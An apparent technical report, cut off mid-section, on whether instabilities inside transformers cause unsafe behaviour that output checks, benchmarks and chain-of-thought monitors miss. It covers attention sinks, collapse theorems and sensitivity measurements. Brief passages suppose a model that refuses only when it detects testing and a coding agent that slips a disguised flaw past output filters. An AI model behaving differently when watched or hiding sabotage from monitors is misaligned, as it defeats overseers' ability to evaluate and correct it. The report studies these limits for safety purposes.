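# Whether internal representation dynamics in transformers cause safety failures that output checks miss

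## How a transformer carries information, and what output checks see

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It turns each piece of a text into a long list of numbers, revises those lists through dozens of layers, and then assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers mostly check whether such a model is safe by examining its output. They give it dangerous requests, read the answers, and filter what it writes once it is in use.

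Checking a model's output may miss problems that start earlier, inside the model. Its internal numbers might pass through an unstable state, where a tiny difference grows or an important one disappears, and the model might then do something unsafe that nobody reading its text had reason to expect. This concern combines several claims that can be true or false independently. Separating them requires understanding how a transformer carries information and how little of that information appears in its text.

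### From tokens to a prediction

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, the vector learned for that vocabulary entry. The vector that the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, vectors of 7,168 numbers and 61 layers, according to the company's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

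In the standard design each layer changes a token's vector twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on the token's vector by itself. Both blocks add their result to the vector they started from. With $x_i^l$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the two steps as follows (they write FFN for the MLP):

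$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l\left(X_{\le i}^{l-1}\right)$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l\left(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\right)$$

Here $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stands for the vectors of token $i$ and all earlier tokens. Each vector is a running sum of the original embedding and whatever each block has added since, and nothing in these equations overwrites it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but which all the layers communicate through. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it by adding the negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. In a standard model the stream is the only route between components, which *Where Is Uncertainty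 Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition.

Attention is the one step at which information passes from one token's stream to another's. Each attention block has many heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one learned matrix to get a query, $q_i$, and multiplies every available token's vector by another to get a key, $k_j$. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$, gives a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

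$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

The head adds to the stream a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, passed through two more learned matrices: $\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$. Since the weights must sum to 1, a head must always attend to something, and the first token often gets a large share of the weight regardless of its meaning (an attention sink).

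The MLP multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues report a common interpretation in which the first matrix holds patterns to detect and the second holds what to add when a pattern appears.

Modern models also normalise the vector before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A variant that needs less computation, RMSNorm, leaves out the subtraction. The block works on this rescaled copy, but the stream itself is not rescaled, and its length tends to grow across layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, measured this growth in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix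 Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how any one layer's share of the stream shrinks as the stream gets longer. A change of fixed size turns a short early vector a good deal and a long late one hardly at all, so the size of an internal change means little unless it is compared with the vector's length.

After the last layer $L$ the model normalises once more and multiplies by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which produces one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. A final softmax makes the logits into probabilities:

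$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\left(\text{LN}(x_i^L)\, W_U\right)$$

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The final vector is a sum, so if we treat the last rescaling as a constant, each logit is also a sum, with a separate term for every head and MLP. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component contributed directly to a given token's logit.

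Each choice among 128,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, but the model computes it from a vector with thousands of entries. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the structure relevant to a prediction is accompanied by much larger background variation in the residual stream. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, one of the regions closest to the prediction had an effective rank in single digits, meaning that its variation filled fewer than about ten dimensions. Later tokens can attend to the rest of the vector, so information that doesn't affect the current token may affect a much later one.

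Some of the newest large models no longer use the plain sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carries four parallel streams per token and mixes them between layers. The team behind the Kimi models replaced the sum with softmax attention over the outputs of earlier layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that this lets the model learn which of those outputs to use. Theorems and measurements about the standard residual stream may not hold for either design.

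### Concepts as directions

If a model has registered that a request is harmful, that fact is seldom stored in any single one of those thousands of numbers. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed vector $d$, and that the dot product $x \cdot d$ measures how strongly the concept is present in activation $x$. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Researchers have since found directions in language models for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that they can both read off and manipulate these directions.

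A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, and a language model surely needs more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which they call superposition. The number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, so tolerating a little overlap makes room for many more concepts.

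Their demonstration used very small networks. Each one compressed a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then estimated the list as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf{T}}h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The outcome depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and with 80 in 20, showed much the same pattern.

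Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference, as the pentagon shows. Its five features are arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. A feature that is fully on also registers at 0.31 on each of its two neighbours, because the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. It registers at −0.81 on the other two features, which ReLU sets to zero. A slightly negative $b$ can cancel the 0.31 as well. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are on at once, the absent feature registers at 0.62, and a $b$ just large enough to cancel one neighbour's interference leaves 0.31. Sparse features are seldom on together like this, so the benefit of storing more features outweighs the interference.

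Interference could matter for safety because an unusual combination of harmless features might add up to a false reading on a direction that governs behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence of a link between interference and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. They also wrote that it is very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks. It is even less clear whether the findings apply to safety failures in a deployed chatbot.

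*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that claims that a model represents a feature as a direction are well defined only relative to a particular model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. So "the refusal direction" is shorthand for a vector that researchers found at certain layers of one model with one set of prompts. Researchers still need to test whether it has the same effect on other prompts.

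### Checks on text and checks on activations

An output-level check is any test, filter or monitor that examines only what a model writes or does. In a refusal benchmark, the most basic kind, a tester sends a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how many the model declines. Testers often mix in harmless requests to catch models that decline everything. In red-teaming, people or other models hunt for inputs that break the model and change their approach as they learn what works. An output filter is a separate classifier that reads a deployed model's answers and blocks the bad ones. Chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning a model writes before its answer and flag signs of bad intent.

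In this report, chain-of-thought monitoring counts as an output check, though people sometimes describe it as a look inside the model. The model produces its reasoning the same way it produces its final answer, by applying the unembedding matrix and choosing a token, so reading the reasoning provides more text but the same kind of evidence.

Researchers use three techniques to study activations directly. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property such as harmful intent. In the crudest version, which the blog Astral Codex Ten describes, researchers average the activations from many contexts that involve a concept, then measure how closely the direction of a new activation matches that average. Steering means adding a vector to the activations as the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes. Activation patching means copying activations from one run into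 another to find out which ones change the output. A probe can show that the activations contain information, but only steering and patching can show that the model uses it.

### Three steps, and two things that are easy to confuse

The worry about internal dynamics needs three things to be true: instability exists inside transformers, it causes unsafe behaviour, and output checks miss it.

Instability here means that small internal changes grow or that distinct internal states collapse into one. Either could result from small effects compounding over many layers. If every layer enlarged a difference by 10%, 61 layers would enlarge it about 335 times. If every layer shrank it by 10%, less than 0.2% of it would remain. Real layers don't apply a constant factor, and their effect depends on the direction of the change and on normalisation.

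One well-documented case comes from training. DeepSeek's parallel streams descend from an earlier design, hyper-connections, in which the matrices that mix the streams could take any values. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, tracked how much those matrices, multiplied together through the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, could amplify a signal. The ideal value is about 1. They found peaks of 3,000, and the training loss jumped at around step 12,000. Their remedy was to force each mixing matrix to have non-negative entries with every row and column summing to 1, so that mixing can no longer enlarge the signal. (The constraint covers only the mixing. What the attention and MLP blocks add on top can still magnify a difference.)

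That is a very clear case of instability, but it doesn't support the rest of the argument, because it damaged a training run rather than anyone's safety, and the engineers could see it in the loss curve.

Fernando and Guitchounts also found evidence of the opposite tendency in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the residual stream to new positions and followed it through the next twelve half-layers. After a displacement at an early layer, the state drifted back towards where it had been. After a displacement at a later layer, it moved systematically but did not return. They call the result preliminary, and it comes from a single model. Still, it suggests that "transformers are unstable" is too coarse a claim to be useful, since a disturbance may fade at one depth and persist at another in the same network.

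It is harder to show that strange activations cause unsafe answers than to show that the two occur together, because a strange prompt could produce both. To test for causation, a researcher has to hold the prompt fixed, change the model's internal state and observe what the model does. Even a clear result shows only that an instability can cause a failure. It doesn't establish whether the failures users encounter arise that way.

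Output checks can miss a failure in two senses. A test before release misses a failure if its results don't predict it, and a monitor misses one if it raises no alarm while the failure is happening. For example, a model may pass every refusal benchmark and later give in to a jailbreak, an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The benchmarks didn't predict this failure, but an output filter may still detect it easily because the harmful instructions are in the answer. An output filter can also miss a failure as it happens, as when a coding agent inserts a well-disguised flaw into a program and the text looks fine. Evidence that nobody predicted a failure is therefore not evidence that nobody could have detected it when it occurred.

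Instability is also different from hidden content, which is information that a model represents stably in its activations but that does not appear in its text. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, illustrate how information can be present but not recovered by the standard readout. For each layer of eight open models, they trained a lens, a corrective map that tries to predict the model's eventual next token from the residual stream at that layer. In two 32-billion-parameter models, the lens at layer 1 already ranked the right token first about 20% of the time. The model's own final readout, applied to the same vectors, recovered almost nothing until the last stretch of layers.

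The example is mild because the token does eventually appear in the text. Some of the 20% may also come from the lens rather than the model, because a trained lens can learn which words commonly follow others. The same doubt applies to every probe.

The two conditions call for different remedies. If small changes grow, the remedy is to alter the network or its training so that they stop growing, as Xie and colleagues did with their matrices. Finding hidden content requires reading the activations, but not altering the network or its training. Reading them may work worse in an unstable model, because a probe at layer 20 is of limited use if the next forty layers can overturn its result.

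### A toy example

A simplified model might have a single refusal coordinate, $r$, which is the dot product of its activation with a refusal direction, and refuse whenever $r$ exceeds 0.50. Real models choose tokens by probability and have no known cut-off this sharp. Suppose one harmful request produces $r = 0.80$ and another $r = 0.52$. The simplified model refuses both, perhaps in the same words, and a refusal benchmark scores both responses as correct.

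Now suppose an odd phrasing, or a long stretch of irrelevant text before the request, lowers the coordinate by 0.05. The model still refuses from the first state, which falls to 0.75, but complies from the second, which falls to 0.47. Before the change, the two states had margins of 0.30 and 0.02, and the output alone did not show this difference.

So far nothing in the example is unstable. The push was 0.05 when it arrived and 0.05 when it took effect, and the second request simply lay close to the line. Instability comes in if the push starts out smaller and grows. Let it enter at an early layer with a size of 0.005. If the later layers leave it as it is, the second state ends at 0.515 and the model refuses. If they multiply it by ten, the model complies, and if they multiply it by a hundred, even the state at 0.80 gives way. In general the answer flips once

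$$g\,\delta \ge r - 0.50$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the push and $g$ the factor by which the layers enlarge it. A model can therefore fail because its margins are thin or because its gain is high, and a record of failures does not tell the two apart.

The benchmark did not predict this failure, but an output filter would still receive the harmful answer. A patient red-teamer could also have found the weak spot from text alone, since each rewording of a request changes $r$ slightly and the model would soon have complied with the request at 0.52. Methods that read activations therefore face a fairly demanding standard, because they have to find small margins sooner than rewording does or find ones that no tester would have thought to try.

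A case of hidden content, by contrast, could involve a second coordinate that tracks whether the model is being tested, with a value of 0.90 while $r$ stays at 0.80. Small pushes would change nothing, and a steadier network would give the same refusal. But if the model refuses only when the second coordinate is high, the benchmark result doesn't show how it will behave in ordinary use, and a probe on that coordinate might be the only warning available before release.

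## Mathematical results on how attention and depth lose information

Attention is a form of averaging, so it makes tokens' vectors more alike. After dozens of layers, every position could end up with the same vector, and the network could no longer tell one word of its input from another. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same nonzero vector has rank one. Yihe Dong and two co-authors proved in 2021 that a network made only of attention layers always collapses this way, at a rate doubly exponential in the number of layers. Real transformers also have residual connections and MLPs, so the theorem doesn't describe them directly, but it identifies a tendency that those parts have to counteract.

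Attention can also fail by averaging too little. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. In entropy collapse, each token puts nearly all its attention on a few others. The random initial weights determine which tokens these are, regardless of the input. Training then tends to become unstable.

### Collapse before training begins

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, calculated when each kind of collapse occurs in a transformer that still has its random starting weights. The main quantity is $\beta$, the scale of the initial query and key weights, which determines how much attention scores differ from one another. A softmax over random scores has the same form as the random energy model, a well-studied system in statistical physics with a sharp transition. For very long sequences and very wide vectors, the transition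 comes at

$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{q(q-p)}}$$

where $q$ is the average squared length of the token vectors and $p$ the average dot product between two different tokens, both divided by the number of dimensions. Normalised tokens that have nothing in common have $q = 1$ and $p = 0$, so $\beta_c$ is about 1.41.

Below $\beta_c$, attention is close to uniform, so every token receives the same average, and a single attention layer without residual connections makes all the vectors point the same way. Above $\beta_c$, the squares of a token's attention weights add up to $1 - \beta_c/\beta$ on average. If the weights were split evenly over $k$ tokens, this sum would be $1/k$. At $\beta = 2\beta_c$ the sum is $1/2$, so each token effectively attends to about two others, however long the text.

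Residual connections hold off rank collapse because they carry each token's old vector past the attention block. Let $\alpha$ be the factor by which the network multiplies the old vector before adding the block's output, and $\rho$ the average cosine similarity between tokens. If we leave out the MLPs and set the scale of the value matrices to 1, Giorlandino and Goldt's update rule for the uniform regime simplifies to

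$$\frac{1-\rho'}{\rho'} = \frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

where $\rho'$ is the similarity one layer later. The ratio $(1-\rho)/\rho$ is large when tokens differ and zero when they are identical. With $\alpha = 1$ it halves at every layer, so tokens that start with a similarity of 0.1 reach 0.99 after ten layers. With $\alpha = 10$ it falls by only 1% a layer, and after 60 layers the similarity is still about 0.17. Deeper networks therefore need stronger residual connections. No residual strength prevents entropy collapse, which requires small initial weights instead.

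To test the theory, Giorlandino and Goldt trained 60-layer BERT-style models on simple children's stories. BERT is an older type of transformer that reads text in both directions. Models that started in either collapsed regime failed to train, as predicted. The theory is less exact for the causal models used in chatbots, where tokens attend only backwards. In these models, the full sequence doesn't collapse, but tokens late in a long sequence can.

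Either failure shows up in the loss curve, as did the exploding mixing matrices that Xie and colleagues found, so such a network is never deployed. The safety question is about milder losses of information in models that have trained well.

### Collapse over long inputs

A causal model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector alone. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that for certain pairs of inputs, such as a text and the same text with its last token repeated, these final vectors become nearly identical as the inputs get longer. They called this representational collapse. Computers store activations with limited precision, often 16 bits, so at some length the difference rounds to zero and the model makes the same prediction for both inputs.

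Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, proved how this relates to rank collapse. In a causal model, the second-to-last token's vector is the one the model would have ended with had the text stopped one token earlier, so comparing the last two vectors amounts to comparing two texts. Let $V$ be the matrix of all final vectors, and $\bar V$ the same matrix with every row replaced by the average row. Then

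$$\lVert V - \bar V\rVert_F < \Delta/2 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \lVert v_n - v_{n-1}\rVert < \Delta$$

Rank collapse implies representational collapse, because if every vector lies within $\Delta/2$ of the average, any two lie within $\Delta$ of each other. The converse is false, since the last two vectors can coincide while the rest stay far apart. The paper associates rank collapse with depth and representational collapse with context length.

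The 2024 paper also describes over-squashing, which results from the shape of the network. Tokens can only attend backwards, so information from an early token has many routes to the last position and information from a late token has few. In a three-layer model reading five tokens, the first token has 15 routes to the end, the fourth has 3 and the fifth has 1. The 2025 paper turns this into a bound on how much a small change to token $i$ can affect the final vector of token $j$:

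$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{routes } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight on one step of a route, summed over heads and adjusted for the residual connection. $C$ is the largest factor by which any layer can stretch a difference. The bound can show that a token has little influence only if the right-hand side is small, and in a deep model it is usually very large. If $C$ were 2, $C^L$ would exceed $10^{18}$ at 61 layers. The derivation also leaves out how the change alters the attention weights.

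In the accompanying experiments, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5, Google's leading model in 2024, a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. When the row reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one", though it found a zero at the start of such a row much more easily. Hinting that the answer might not be a one helped significantly, so the zero was still available to the model, which failed to retrieve it without the hint. The mistakes were also visible in the output.

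### One instruction among ten thousand tokens

A single attention head can lose track of an instruction through the arithmetic of softmax alone. Suppose one instruction token has a score 5 points above those of the $n-1$ other tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

Since $e^5$ is about 148, the instruction gets 0.60 of the attention in a text of 100 tokens and 0.015 in a text of 10,000. Its score is the same in both, but the longer text divides the attention among more tokens.

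| Tokens in the text | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.60 | Weight if the lead grows with $\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 | 0.77 |

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that, with a fixed softmax temperature, attention weights fall in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. To prevent this, a token's score must lead the others by a margin that grows with the logarithm of $n$. A trained model can't keep increasing that margin, because a finite vocabulary limits how far apart its scores can be. Petar Veličković and colleagues used that limit to prove that attention over all tokens must eventually spread out as texts get longer.

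Developers can counter dilution by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with $\log n$, as in the table's last column, where the factor is 1 at 100 tokens. They can also keep most tokens from receiving any weight. Sparse alternatives to softmax give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failed retrieval at around a million tokens to dilution and considers choosing a shortlist of documents first.

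Attention entropy collapses if the inverse temperature grows faster than a critical scale, and the leading tokens remain unseparated if it grows more slowly. Theorists have derived different laws for this scale, from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) attributes the differences to different assumptions about how many tokens score close to the maximum.

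The example is much simpler than a real model, where some of the many heads may pick up the instruction early and pass it on. Still, it shows how a safety instruction could plausibly work in a short conversation but weaken in a long one. A benchmark of short prompts would miss this weakening, but adding padding before each request might reveal it.

### How an attention sink forms

Attention sinks are more common in larger models. Barbero and colleagues found that 78% of heads in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version. Sinks usually occur with massive activations, a few entries in the first token's vector that grow thousands of times larger than is typical.

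Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process through Llama and Qwen models. It starts in one or two early blocks. In Qwen3 8B, the main one is the MLP of the seventh layer out of 36. For a few output entries $k$, this MLP computes approximately

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ a very large number. The entries share almost the same $s$, so a token that lines up with it sets them all off together. The residual stream then carries the huge values forward, since later blocks add amounts two or three orders of magnitude smaller. Near the end of the network, other blocks add values of the same size and opposite sign, which cancel them.

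Normalisation links these activations to attention. If a vector has one entry of 1,000 and 4,095 entries of about 1, RMSNorm scales the large entry to about 64 and the others to about 0.06. The next attention block therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the token's content was, and heads can learn queries that match the nearly constant key that this vector produces. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds very little to the residual stream.

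A head can do nothing by attending to the first token. One head in Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports similar switching in many heads of Llama and OLMo.

Massive activations stay almost constant across inputs and layers, so they are not instability in the sense used here. A monitor that flagged any very large activation would flag every prompt.

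### Why models have sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, from "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they removed the special token that normally opens the text. They also trained small models on different context lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens and many more at longer lengths. Removing the opening token is a crude test, though. In one model that had always seen this token in training, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, and some of that increase may come from the unfamiliar input.

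Another explanation for sinks is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so an idle head must still put its attention somewhere. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which lacks this constraint, and sinks did not emerge in models of up to a billion parameters. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which the model must average the earlier tokens when it sees a trigger and output zero otherwise. It proves that any single-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on a sink whenever there is no trigger. Models with ReLU attention solved the same task without sinks. The theorem is about why idle heads attend to a sink, so it hardly conflicts with the brake account, which is about what they achieve by doing so.

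Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace attention sinks to the early layer that creates the massive activations. In the models they examined, sinks appeared in the next layer. They then masked some of the entries that feed the sink, which weakened it without removing it. With this change, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B improved on all five benchmarks in one comparison, by less than a percentage point each. They conclude that sinks are useful but stronger than they need to be.

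Attention sinks can persist when massive activations are suppressed, so massive activations can't be their only cause. Sun and colleagues suppressed each separately by changing the architecture or training, without making the model worse at predicting text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another training change that suppressed massive activations but left the sinks. Sinks may also have more than one function. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues found that some sinks in vision transformers let a head do nothing, while others broadcast the same information to many tokens. Adding gates that can switch heads off eliminated the first kind and increased the second.

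### Clamping dimensions and splitting the stream

In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held three massive dimensions of Llama-3-8B at zero or at their typical value throughout the network. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. Attention entropy rose from 1.37 to 3.84, roughly equivalent to going from attending evenly to 4 tokens to attending evenly to 47. Li's measure of how far attention can temporarily enlarge a difference between tokens rose from 1.4 to 7.4, which supports the idea that sinks have a damping effect in this model.

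The same intervention left the sinks in place in two older models, GPT-2 and Pythia-410m. Prediction loss still more than doubled in all three models, while clamping random dimensions barely raised it, so the missing sinks can't be the only cause. Li used only eight sequences, and clamping a dimension everywhere is a drastic change to a network that has learned to rely on it. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained without massive activations from the start might perform well.

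Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether models create these outliers because one residual stream has to serve as both scratchpad and answer. Vemula gave small models, of 160 and 290 million parameters, a scratch stream that layers could erase and a protected stream from which the model read its answer. The outlier reappeared in the protected stream. In the larger model, it was 7.0 times the median dimension, compared with 28.3 times in a standard transformer, but it was more concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream concentrated it further.

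Vemula takes this as evidence that the outliers serve a function. But the outlier in the protected stream may simply have been copied from the scratch stream, because the map between them starts out as a plain copy and the outlier sat on the same dimension in both. A comparison model that normalised its queries and keys reached about the same loss with a small outlier that was no longer concentrated on the first token. So the function, if there is one, doesn't seem to require a large outlier concentrated on that token.

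### What the theorems can support

These results bear on whether instability exists, but even there they need care because Giorlandino and Goldt's theory describes random weights, the representational collapse theorem describes a limit for particular inputs, and the dilution formula describes one head. Training considerably changes how much of the difference between tokens survives. Li multiplied together GPT-2's attention matrices, averaged over heads, and found that a common eigenvalue-based estimate of the differences remaining after 12 layers was too low by a factor of about 29 million. When Li included the residual path, about 0.4 of the difference remained, which is far from collapse.

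None of the theorems is about unsafe behaviour. To connect dilution with a jailbreak, for instance, researchers would have to show that a longer prompt reduces the attention on a safety instruction, that this lowers the model's refusal coordinate, and that restoring the attention restores the refusal. The theorems are a reason to test long contexts and late tokens first, but they don't establish how small the margins are in a trained model.

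## Measurements of instability in trained models

Researchers can measure directly whether a trained model amplifies small differences. They run the model once, run it again with a slight change to an activation, and compare the two runs at every later layer. If the difference has size $\delta_0$ at the start and $\delta_K$ after $K$ layers, its average logarithmic growth per layer is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\,\ln\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}$$

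This number is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, a measure from the study of chaotic systems such as the weather. Differences grow when the exponent is positive and shrink when it is negative. A difference that grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer has an exponent of 0.18 and is about 340 times its original size after 32 layers. With a factor of 0.9, the exponent is −0.11 and about 3% of the difference remains after 32 layers.

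How much a small change to the input grows depends heavily on its direction. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The capital of France is" and calculated how such a change would affect the model's final vector. The change grew by a factor of 615 in the most sensitive direction and 31 in the fiftieth most sensitive, and it almost vanished in the least sensitive of the 4,096 directions. Exponents usually describe the most sensitive direction, but a random disturbance in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any one direction. Researchers may also correct an exponent for the growth of the residual stream with depth.

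### Sensitive layers, less sensitive stacks

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) measured how these exponents change during training, using saved checkpoints of two small Pythia models. The table gives the values at the start and end of training. The last row converts the whole-stack exponents into the total factor by which the model can enlarge a difference.

| Measure | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | Pythia-160M (12 layers) |
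|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of a single layer, corrected for vector length | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per layer, uncorrected | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Total stretch in the most sensitive direction | about 190 → 700 | about 220 → 1,000 |

By the end of training, a typical layer could enlarge a difference about tenfold, compared with about twofold at the start. The whole stack changed much less. In the smaller model, the stack's exponent had settled by step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training, while individual layers kept getting more sensitive.

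The two results are compatible because successive layers are sensitive in different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate of a vector by ten and the next multiplies the second coordinate by ten. Each layer has a gain of ten, but together they don't enlarge any difference by a hundred. Farid measured the alignment between layers with a ratio that equals 1 when each layer's most enlarged direction matches the next layer's most sensitive one. In Pythia-160M, the ratio fell from 0.52 to 0.22 during training. If it had ended at 1, the model's total stretch would have been in the tens of trillions rather than about 1,000.

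So a count of sensitive layers greatly overstates how unstable the network is. Farid calls the overall stretching moderate, which is fair compared with that hypothetical figure, but stretching by a factor of 1,000 could still affect a decision with a thin margin. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the measurements used eight prompts of 16 tokens each and did not cover safety.

Farid also looked for rank collapse. The test scales every token's vector to length 1, averages them, and takes the length of the average, which is 1 if they all point the same way. In a GPT-2 with random weights, this value rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over twelve layers, much as the theory predicts. In the trained GPT-2, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The trained model's vectors point in similar directions from the start, but they don't become steadily more alike with depth.

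### Rounding errors

Because of rounding, even two runs on the same prompt can differ slightly if the hardware adds numbers in a different order. Islam and colleagues studied what happens to differences this small in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They nudged the input embeddings by amounts from about $10^{-10}$ up to 0.1 and found three regimes:

- In the stable regime, rounding erases the nudge and the final vector is identical to the last bit. For the France prompt the limit was close to $10^{-10}$ in every direction they tried.
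- In the chaotic regime, the nudge survives but rounding errors dominate what follows. Differences grow by similar amounts whatever their direction.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the nudge is large enough to outweigh the rounding, and sensitive directions again produce more growth than insensitive ones.

Higher numerical precision moved the boundaries between the regimes but did not remove them.

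The study reports gains above a million in the chaotic regime, partly because gain is the change in output divided by a very small change in input. If an input change of $10^{-10}$ alters a single rounding step and the final vector moves by $10^{-4}$, the gain is a million even though the vector has hardly moved. When Islam and colleagues averaged over 100 slightly noisy runs, one measured gain fell from above 900 to about 600, close to the 615 that the network's derivatives imply. The excess came from rounding rather than from anything the model had learned.

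To test whether such jumps can change the next word, they constructed an input at which the top two tokens were almost tied, then moved around it in steps of $10^{-10}$. The top token differed between about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points. On ordinary prompts, the top token led by 0.5 to 1.0 logits on average, and in three of the four sets of prompts the tiny perturbations left this gap unchanged to four decimal places. Rounding seems able to change the next word only when the top two tokens are already very nearly tied.

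The study also offers a direct, if small, comparison between harmful and harmless prompts. Islam and colleagues nudged each prompt in a series of tiny steps and calculated the average gain from one step to the next:

| Model | Harmful requests | Factual questions | Prompts in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 million | 8.8 million | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.68 million | 0.26 million | 10 |

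Harmful requests produced the higher average gain in one model and the lower in the other. The median gain was zero in all four cases, so rare jumps determine these averages, and a two- or threefold difference between them means little. The results show no sign that a model is numerically less stable when it handles a dangerous request. The paper leaves the connection between numerical chaos and adversarial attacks to future work. It suggests that rounding explains many failures of multi-model systems, but it did not test any.

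### From a hidden difference to a different word

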